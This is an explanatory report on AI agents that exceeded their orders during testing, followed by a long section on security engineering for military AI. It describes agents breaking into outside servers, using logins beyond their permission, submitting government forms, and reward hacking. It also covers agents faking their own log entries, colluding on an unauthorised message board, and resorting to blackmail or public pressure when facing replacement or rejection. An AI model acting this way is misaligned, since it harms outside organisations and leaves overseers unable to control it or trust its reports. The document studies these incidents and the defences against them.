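AI agents have already acted outside their orders and harmed outside organisations. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached several other organisations. The agents were still trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and none of these incidents involved a weapon. There is much less evidence on whether a future system might also resist people who try to correct it.

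### How an ordinary task goes out of bounds

An agent can exceed its scope without any wish to rebel. Suppose a police force gives an agent 4,000 unreviewed camera alerts, tells it to "clear the backlog" by morning, and judges it by how many alerts remain. The agent can get a perfect score by closing every alert unread. If it needs a record from a database it can't open, it may use someone else's login. The instruction is also ambiguous, because the force meant "review the alerts", but deleting them would clear the backlog too.

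Training can encourage this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the software checks only the result, it also rewards cheating that produces the right result, which researchers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle, collecting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In a recent case, a model had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score.

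Obstacles have a similar effect. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training in May 2026 had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time and tried to break through to the internet, but failed. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, although the site gave it no way to set one. It took administrator rights over its machine, changed the time and earned a reward for doing so.

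### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, the company left out the safeguards it puts on its public products. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

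Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. From 8 July, agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face.

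Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and accessed passwords and a limited amount of internal data. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, so the loss of control also caused a leak. On the way, they used an account at another, unnamed organisation and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

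Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. They had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they concluded that the scoring software would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

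Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the trouble. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in, so an impossible task and a very large reasoning budget were a particularly bad combination.

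METR read the agents' chains of thought, the text that models write as they work through a problem, and found that agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, then joined because it would help the others. This doesn't support an earlier report by Fortune (2026) that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company's systems, but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated that message as authorisation, although no person had authorised anything. A few agents refused to take part. More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined.

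The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, all of them small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scoring, not a human reader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring software ultimately reads, yet METR found the faked entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true only if the software reads a different record from those transcripts. METR relied on AI models to read most of the material and couldn't rule out more skilful fakes.

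Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the next day.

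Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack by cutting off the agents. OpenAI, which operated them, did not connect them to the attack until a week later, on 20 July.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three. In each one, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from the computers of a fictional company. The instructions didn't say which computers it was allowed to attack. They did say it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

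Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of its announcement, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

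Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to end its task. SecurityWeek reports that the model repeatedly tried to abandon the exercise once it determined that it couldn't reach its target. Only 1% of its recorded reasoning mentioned the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party. A working way to end the task might have prevented the incident.

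In July, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. The later assessment withdraws much of this defence. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the run to separate copies of the model that lacked the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

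Anthropic now describes the problem as a combination of recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The company also concedes that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to the OpenAI agents, because a model's chain of thought is useful evidence but can leave things out.

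In July, the research model's decision to stop had suggested that newer models might behave better, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to do so, so clearer instructions might have helped in that case.

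Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The models' output described the environment as simulated each time, and this time that was correct, so the rates may be different on a real network.

### False forms on government websites

In October 2026 the State Department said that an Anthropic model had filed 20 visa applications on the department's real website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems.

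Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the agencies involved. In one case it describes, a model couldn't get a practice version of a government form to work, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Some of the visa applications may have come about this way, but nobody has publicly confirmed the link. An agent also submitted a federal form despite a clear instruction not to, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese summary of Washington Post reporting.

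In a test on 18 July, another Claude model came across a website that collects tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting of someone near the crime scene and submitted it. Anthropic says the model seemed to be producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

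These incidents did little damage, and there is no sign that the models reached anyone's private data through the forms. Similar incidents could matter more in a surveillance system, where a false tip becomes a record that other software can search. A detective who found the invented sighting a year later might reasonably assume that a witness had sent it.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa forms prompted the first "action" by the White House's new AI task force. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, said the company's disclosures didn't go far enough and urged it to investigate the causes more deeply.

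### Might a future system resist correction?

An agent that exceeds its scope may still stop when told to. The stronger claim is that future systems may resist correction, for example by deceiving their operators or preventing a shutdown.

The best argument that an AI agent could act outside its orders is that it can't finish its task after someone switches it off, so almost any task gives it a reason to stay on. This doesn't require malice or an instinct for survival. Suppose an army tells an agent to keep a surveillance network running for 30 days, and on the twelfth day an officer orders a shutdown for repairs. If training has rewarded the agent for getting past obstacles, it may treat the order as another obstacle.

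The most direct evidence comes from staged tests. Claude models facing replacement resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic first suspected that its later training had encouraged the blackmail. It now thinks the model learned the behaviour from its initial training text, which includes stories about evil AI, and that later training failed to suppress it. Anthropic (2026) has since run simulations to look for serious misbehaviour by agents, using models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek.

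In a small case outside the laboratory, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Although a blog post was its only means of pressure, the agent was disputing a human decision, which is closer to resisting correction than anything in the visa incident.

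Sceptics reply that the scenario is speculative. Researchers design staged tests to make misbehaviour possible and tempting, so a figure like 96% shows what a model can do in that situation but gives very little evidence of how often the situation will arise. Anthropic found no evidence in its four incidents of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. The OpenAI agents rebuilt their message board after a repair had removed it, but they were still trying to pass the same test. OpenAI's leaders hadn't yet understood that the board existed and hadn't ordered the agents to stop using it.

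The critics also object that talk of rebellious machines draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Khlaaf and colleagues similarly complain that American policy neglects surveillance and targeting. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this objection, because OpenAI could have prevented it without any theory of machine rebellion, by acting on an alert in June.

The critics are right that resistance to human correction remains unproven outside staged tests and minor cases. Their claim that worrying about it is a distraction is weaker, because some of the same work helps with both accidents today and resistance later. An army could, for example, test whether its agents obey a stop order in the middle of a long task. Such tests would also help settle the dispute, since an agent that has only exceeded its orders by mistake should stop when told to.

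The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of agent misbehaviour to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR covered neither question in its six days at OpenAI, and both remain open. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. METR reviewed that report, but it covers the models of summer 2025, which were much less capable than Mythos 5.

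### What carries over to military use

Like the agents in these tests, military agents use software tools and hold login credentials, sometimes very powerful ones if the account of the Accenture contractor's agent is right. They may also work for long periods without supervision. Anthropic's test runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so every run lasted longer than a supervisor's eight-hour shift.

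Running many agents at once adds a risk specific to secret work. OpenAI's agents often began by leaving notes for themselves in shared storage, where other agents found them. Suppose an intelligence agency runs one agent on reports about China and another on reports about Iraq, and each can read only its own reports. If they share a temporary folder, the second agent might find an informant's name in the first agent's notes. The name would leak even though both agents had stayed within their permissions.

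Military cyber operations resemble the tests most closely. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Claude has reportedly supported such operations, along with intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But a military cyber unit might tell an agent to do that. The agent could then repeat Opus 4.7's mistake during a war by mistaking a hospital for an enemy ministry with a similar name.

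The tests also exaggerate the danger for most users because the models ran without their normal safeguards. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT. An office that uses an agent to summarise reports can keep all those protections, but a cyber unit may have to remove some because they would block the attacks it wants to carry out.

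Isolation makes a bigger difference, because an agent on SIPRNet can't fill in a form on a public website. But OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed their test agents were offline. Even if the isolation holds, an agent that finds an unexpected route to another computer could do damage within the secret network.

Many military agents also have narrower jobs than the agents in these tests. An agent that only drafts award submissions has few tools and little reason to look for more. In the classified deployment that Lauren Kahn described, Claude wasn't connected to effectors. Anthropic says today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

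An agent with no link to a weapon could still misdirect a strike by changing the records behind it. For example, an agent told to remove inconsistencies from a target database might find two sets of coordinates for the same building and overwrite the correct one. An officer would then approve the strike and the missile would fly to the coordinates in the order, so neither the weapon's log nor the approval record would show that an agent had exceeded its instructions.

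## Which engineering measures help, and how much?

Isolation and narrow permissions can prevent many leaks. In tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, mathematically checked software kept professional hackers out of a helicopter's flight controls. No comparable measure ensures that a recognition model picks the right target, or lets an operator recall a weapon whose radio link an enemy is jamming. For those failures, engineers mostly have to limit how much harm a weapon or an agent can do, and the limits usually make these systems less useful.

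### Air gaps and one-way links

Staff have to carry files across an air gap, and spies have exploited this for years. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared the 17 publicly known sets of malware that spies had built to cross air gaps, and all of them relied on USB drives. The malware usually infects an internet-connected office computer and waits for someone to plug in a drive. It copies itself onto the drive, runs when the drive is plugged into an isolated computer, and hides stolen files on the drive for the return trip. In rarer cases, an accomplice on site apparently prepared the drive and brought back the results without using a connected computer. An air gap doesn't stop that accomplice, who can already use the isolated computer.

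In 2008, malicious code crossed the air gap between the American military's unclassified and classified networks. Someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to remarks by Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn that CHDS, a homeland-security education centre, reproduces. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the code on the drive spread undetected on both networks and could have sent data to servers under foreign control. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* covers a dispute about who was responsible. Lynn maintained that the code "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but wouldn't discuss the evidence.

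The Pentagon then banned thumb drives. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, still copied entire databases onto removable media, as emptywheel's blog post *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* points out. Manning was an authorised user, so keeping outsiders off the network made no difference. An air gap also doesn't stop a backdoor if staff carry the program containing it from NIPRNet to SIPRNet.

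Spies still think attacks on isolated systems are worth the effort. A group called GoldenJackal attacked isolated government systems between May 2022 and March 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Advanced Threat Group GoldenJackal Exploits Air-Gapped Systems*. One victim was a government organisation in the European Union. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how the group gave infected computers different jobs, such as collecting files, passing on commands or sending out the stolen material.

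Seventeen known tools in about 15 years is a small number, which suggests that air gaps deter most attackers. But there are probably others, because isolated computers don't send reports to security companies, and several known tools ran for years before anyone found them. ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using the more exotic methods that researchers have demonstrated for getting data across an air gap without a drive. An agency with a limited budget should therefore control its USB ports before it shields its rooms. Prompt updates would also help, though isolated computers tend to get them late. More than three-quarters of the tools used malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drives, and Microsoft has repeatedly patched flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts.

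A one-way transfer device, or data diode, can replace some of the hand-carried drives. It has a light transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with no return path. If it points inwards, drone video can enter a secret network but nothing can leave through the diode. A malicious file could still come in with the video and alter records. If it points outwards, a radar station can send readings to headquarters but nobody can use that connection to send the station commands. This protects control of the station better than its secrets, because malware can send data out without receiving orders. About half of the tools in ESET's study worked this way, with their tasks built in. In either direction, the receiver can't request lost data again and engineers can't make repairs through the diode.

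### What a model or an agent can reach

An army that runs a language model on its own computers doesn't have to send its questions to an outside company, but it has to pay for the hardware and bring in every new version of the model. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reports that Amazon and Palantir supply infrastructure for running AI tools inside classified networks. Running the model locally doesn't change what its weights have memorised, which is the problem differential privacy addresses.

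A local model would not necessarily have prevented the leak that WIRED's sources described, because the contractor's agent could still have sent passwords to an outside website. The network also has to block outgoing connections, except to a short list of approved addresses. A coding agent could not then look up most documentation or download most software packages, so staff would have to provide approved copies.

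Filtering retrieval by clearance addresses leaks between colleagues. The software should check the user's permissions before the model receives any text. If the model receives everything and is told not to mention the restricted parts, it may reveal them in response to an unusual question. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, a defence-journal essay, warns that a model could show someone material above their clearance even when that person meant no harm.

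Filtering is sound in principle, but much of the public case for it comes from companies that sell it, and they don't give error rates. Filtering also depends on correct labels. If an archive holds 200,000 reports and 0.5% are labeled less sensitive than they are, the filter will let 1,000 reports through to people who shouldn't see them. Stricter labeling would reduce that number but hide useful reports from analysts who need them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that a filter on documents can't protect a secret that a developer has written into the model's standing instructions. Developers should assume that users can recover those instructions, and should keep passwords out of them.

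Under *least privilege*, an AI agent's account has only the rights its task requires. An agent repairing one script could get a login that opens only the script's folder, can't read stored passwords and expires after two hours. Even if the agent then follows a hidden instruction to steal the password file, the operating system blocks the request. Some rules also require a person's approval, for example before the agent deletes records or contacts a new address.

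Software outside the model has to enforce these rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway, so a written instruction would have been weak protection. Setting the rules takes time because someone must work out which rights each task needs. An agent with too few rights will often get stuck, so it also needs a way to report that it can't finish.

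### Logs and retention

Logs rarely prevent leaks, but they let investigators find out what an intruder or an agent copied, and the chance of being caught may deter an employee. A log doesn't help if the suspect can edit it. OpenAI's agents tried to fake entries in their own records, so an agent should be able to add to its log but not change or delete entries. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include misusing logs among the things an insider can do, and recommend separating duties. For instance, the administrator who runs the agents shouldn't also control their logs.

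Checking the logs takes staff time even if software picks out the unusual searches. Suppose 10,000 staff each make 50 searches a day and software flags 0.1% of them. That produces 500 alerts a day. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, about ten people would need to work on them full time.

Deleting data early does less to limit the damage the longer an intruder stays undetected. If an operator keeps footage for 30 days, an intruder who copies everything for 60 days gets 90 days of footage. Keeping footage for only seven days cuts the amount stored by about three-quarters, but the same intruder still gets 67 days of footage, only about one-quarter less. Short storage therefore works best with monitoring that catches intruders quickly.

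If footage is deleted quickly, detectives may not have last month's recordings when they need them. An operator can keep the clips that belong to an open case and delete the rest. The operator should keep access logs longer than the footage, because misuse may come to light only years later. A log entry with the officer's name, the plate searched and the stated reason reveals less than the footage, though it still reveals something about the person searched for.

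### Authenticated orders, updates and data

An authenticated link keeps a drone from obeying an enemy's false orders. The pilot's station and the drone share a secret key, which the station uses to compute a short code from each message. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores any message whose code doesn't match. A counter in each message lets the drone reject old orders that the enemy has recorded and sent again. The calculation takes very little time, but armies have to distribute keys and replace them when a drone is lost, which is hard with thousands of cheap drones.

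Authentication fails if the enemy gets the key or takes over a computer that holds it. At the hacking conference DEF CON, hackers got into an unprotected quadcopter through a flaw in its video camera, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. They overwrote the encryption keys for its control link, without breaking the encryption itself, and flew the quadcopter back to their own base.

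Digital signatures protect software updates in a similar way. The manufacturer signs a file with a private key, and the drone uses a matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file since. This stops an attacker who controls only the download server, but one who gets into the manufacturer's development system may be able to get a malicious file signed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend reproducible builds, in which separate teams turn the same source code into a program and compare the results. A difference would reveal tampering with one team's tools, but the comparison would not detect source code that was malicious to begin with.

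Records of where training data came from help counter data poisoning. If investigators learn that an enemy recruited a contractor, they can find every photograph the contractor supplied and retrain the model without them. Until then, they can't tell from the records which photographs are poisoned, because a few hundred bad files can come from a supplier with an impeccable history.

Adversarial training is meant to make a recognition model harder to fool. Developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. If θ stands for the model's weights, training looks for

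the θ that minimises the average of [ the largest L(x + δ, y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the worst error an attacker can cause by changing each pixel by at most ε. Ordinary training minimises only the error on the unaltered image x. If finding each attack takes ten passes through the model, training against attacks takes roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training. The resulting model also usually does somewhat worse on unaltered images.

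Training a model on altered images makes it harder to fool with the same kinds of alteration, but an enemy can use others. The defence-journal essay reports that the US Army Research Laboratory used stickers on vehicles to keep AI systems from identifying them as military targets, in both urban and forest settings. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so training against small changes across the whole image may not help. Developers can add stickers to the training images, but the enemy can then try netting or paint.

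### HACMS and the limits of proof

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that software is free of certain mistakes, which testing can reveal but usually can't rule out. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code does it in every case. DARPA tried this on drones in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a demanding test in which a "red team" of professional hackers played the enemy, with all the source code and design documents but no physical access. The team first attacked the original vehicles for six weeks and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The hackers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they also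 soon controlled the entire system of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to such attacks.

The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the drone would drop any badly formed or unauthenticated message. They also proved its software free of a large class of memory errors, which let attackers overwrite parts of a program. The red team got another six weeks and failed to break in. The new version still lacked about 20% of the original's ability to follow a route by GPS.

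For the next test, the researchers assumed that some software would always be unsafe. They divided the computer that communicates with the ground into two partitions, one for the checked code and another for ordinary camera software. An operating-system core called seL4 kept the partitions apart, and its developers had proved that it does so. The red team received full administrative control of the camera partition. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was in the air but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight. They also failed on Little Bird, and DARPA repeated that test in the air with two pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

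This evidence is unusually strong for a security measure, because the same kind of team that succeeded before the change failed after it. Most of the evidence comes from DARPA and people who worked there, but the protected quadcopter also withstood attacks at DEF CON.

However, the proofs did not cover all of the drone's behaviour. The programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The researchers had proved that the drone would eventually act on any valid order that reached it, but jamming can stop orders from arriving. An enemy with the operator's key could send orders that the drone would accept as valid. Verified code can also follow a false GPS signal while working as designed.

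Losing the camera software matters more for an AI weapon than it did in the test, where the quadcopter could fly without it. If a weapon uses that software to choose targets, an attacker who controls its partition may be able to choose them, even if the flight controls are intact. Verifying the recognition model itself is much harder, because a proof requires a precise definition of correct behaviour. Engineers can define a valid message, but nobody has a mathematical definition of how an enemy truck looks from every angle and in all weather.

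A proof can also rest on a wrong assumption. Fisher and colleagues describe CompCert, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor and comes with a proof of correctness. An independent researcher found bugs in it, some in a part the proof didn't cover and others in the description of the hardware. He found no errors of the most dangerous kind, which he had found in every other such program he tested.

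Proving software correct also takes a lot of work. The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to write. Proving it correct took another 11, plus nine to improve the tools. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, the F-35's more than 20 million lines would take about 22,000 person-years. Fisher and colleagues instead advise verifying the parts that protect everything else, as HACMS did, and isolating the rest. When running, seL4 needed only about 10% more processor cycles than an unverified competitor to pass a message between programs.

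*Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) cites a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. The article gives no calculation for the estimate, and all three writers work for or advise DARPA. They acknowledge that large neural networks give attackers new openings and that DARPA is still exploring how to secure them.

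The tools worked well about a decade ago, but adoption has been slow. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) reports that the Air Force agreed in June 2025 to apply them to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, in a project of about 24 months. Testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and the Air Force hopes to do more of that checking while programmers are still writing the code. If this works, the time saved in testing might make up for some of the time that proof takes.

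### Simple limits on complicated machines

Engineers can't prove that a complicated controller will always behave safely, but they may be able to prove that a simpler one will intervene in time. The complicated program flies the drone while the simple one monitors a few measurements and takes over near a limit. In the last phase of the HACMS programme, both aircraft received a verified geofence, which overrides all other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. In the programme's final demonstration, the geofence still worked when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malware and when a camera arrived with malware already installed.

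The simple program has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose a quadcopter flies at 20 metres per second, the program needs one second to react, and the drone can slow by 4 metres per second each second.

stopping distance = 20 × 1 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 70 metres

The program must therefore take over at least 70 metres from the edge, and earlier if the wind is strong or the drone's position is uncertain. The drone cannot use that strip. A geofence also depends on accurate position data, so false GPS signals could lead the drone across the real boundary without the program detecting it.

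A time limit is harder to defeat because a drone can carry its own clock. If a faulty drone attacks a wrong target once every two hours on average, switching off its weapons after 30 minutes limits the expected number of wrongful attacks to 0.25, even if nobody notices the fault. A limit of one shot makes a second wrongful attack impossible. A rule about target types is weaker. A weapon that may attack only radars is less likely to hit a bus than one that may attack vehicles, but its software could still mistake something else for a radar.

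The same approach works for AI agents. A small program could let an agent propose changes to a target database while keeping the old coordinates and requiring a second person to approve any change of more than 20 metres. It could also suspend the agent after ten changes in an hour. The program can enforce both rules without interpreting the agent's reasoning. An agent could still do harm with nine small changes, so the limits have to suit the task.

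A stop command needs the same independence, because a message asking the model to stop is only more text for it to interpret. Operators can stop an agent more reliably by ending its process, cancelling its logins and cutting its network connection, and they need a list of every copy that is running. On a weapon, the order should go to the simple controller, not the targeting software. A drone also has to authenticate the order, or an enemy could ground a whole fleet with one transmission. HACMS's proof that a valid order will "eventually" take effect is useful, but it sets no deadline. A weapon's designers would need to prove that the weapon stops within a certain number of seconds.

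### When the link is lost

A stop command works only if it reaches the weapon. If a drone needs its radio link to attack, an enemy can protect a target by jamming the link. If the drone can attack without the link, jamming won't stop it, but its own side can't stop it either while the link is down. Better radios make jamming harder, but a hill or a broken antenna can still cut the link, so designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do when it loses the link.

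Returning to base is usually safest for civilians, but an enemy could then use a jammer to send home every drone that approached. The flight back also depends on navigation, which Iran claims to have exploited against the RQ-170. A returning drone may reveal where its base is, or alarm air-defence crews who can't identify it.

A drone that loses contact can loiter, circling where it is or at an agreed safe point, to give the link time to recover. This suits short interruptions, such as when the drone flies behind a mountain. During prolonged jamming, a loitering drone burns fuel and is an easy target for enemy gunners, and it needs another rule for what to do when fuel runs low.

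Self-destruction keeps a drone's data and recognition model out of enemy hands. But the enemy could then destroy drones by jamming them instead of firing expensive missiles, and debris or an exploding warhead could kill people below. Self-destruction makes most sense for a cheap drone over open water or empty land. An army that mainly wants to protect secrets could have the drone erase its memory instead.

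When a drone loses its link, continuing the attack is the only choice that defeats jamming. The danger depends on what the drone is allowed to attack. If it is flying to a bridge that an officer has approved, it can do limited harm, although a school bus might drive onto the bridge after the approval. A drone that keeps searching for new targets could make repeated mistakes, and nobody would be able to intervene.

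A compromise is to make the drone's permission to attack expire after a time T unless the operator's station renews it. The station keeps renewing it while the link works, so jamming for less than T has no effect. If the link stays down, the drone may attack for at most T before it has to return or loiter. A longer T therefore lets the weapon withstand longer jamming, but also lets it attack for longer outside its operators' control.

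Suppose a jammer reaches 10 kilometres around an enemy depot and the drone flies at 100 kilometres per hour. The drone needs six minutes to fly from the edge of the jammed area to the depot, so permission that lasts one minute would expire before it arrived. If the drone averages one wrongful attack every two hours, a T of six minutes gives an expected 0.05 wrongful attacks after it loses contact, and a T of one hour gives 0.5. A T of just over six minutes is enough for this mission, and anything much longer adds risk with little benefit. The enemy can respond with a stronger jammer, and the army will then be tempted to lengthen T.

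HACMS researchers gave the quadcopter a way to detect an attacker flooding its radio channel and respond according to the mission. This doesn't solve the dilemma, because choosing the response is still a decision about acceptable risk. Permission that expires works best for targets that don't move, and continuing to search without a link is the hardest choice to defend.

### How many clean tests are enough?

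An army can learn how often a weapon fails by testing it, but rare failures take an enormous number of tests to rule out. Suppose the weapon fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so

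p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 50 a day, that would take 600 days. If one trial fails, the army needs about 47,000 in total. Any update that changes the weapon's behaviour makes the earlier results less relevant, and a modern drone may receive several updates in 600 days.

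The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and take place under varied conditions. Flying the same route 1,000 times on sunny afternoons reveals almost nothing about fog. Simulation can supply millions of varied trials, but it can't test the weapon against dangers that the simulator's designers didn't think of.

An adaptive enemy makes the calculation even less valid, because the enemy doesn't choose situations at random. Suppose a detector misses a tank only when a certain pattern of shadows falls on the turret, which happens in one of every 100,000 ordinary scenes. The detector has about a 74% chance of passing 30,000 random trials without a mistake. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every tank, the detector may miss nearly all of them. Fisher and colleagues make the same distinction for software, where safety engineers usually assume that failures are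 random and independent, but a well-informed adversary can deliberately push a system into the conditions where it fails.

### Red teams

An army can have a red team attack its own system to look for those conditions before an enemy finds them. This simulates an adaptive enemy better than random testing does, because the red team also learns from each attempt. HACMS used a red team to expose the original weaknesses and to check the repairs. But a red team's failure to break in is evidence only about the methods it tried in the time it had, and there is no equivalent of the 3/n formula for calculating a failure rate from six weeks without a break-in.

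Red-teaming of battlefield AI is at a much earlier stage. In March 2025 DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme that aims to build a model AI red team for the military. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said there were no well-developed ways to test AI systems already deployed on the battlefield for weaknesses. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they have far more control over the conditions than an enemy would. According to DARPA's programme page, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, the risks of these systems in military operations "remain largely unknown".

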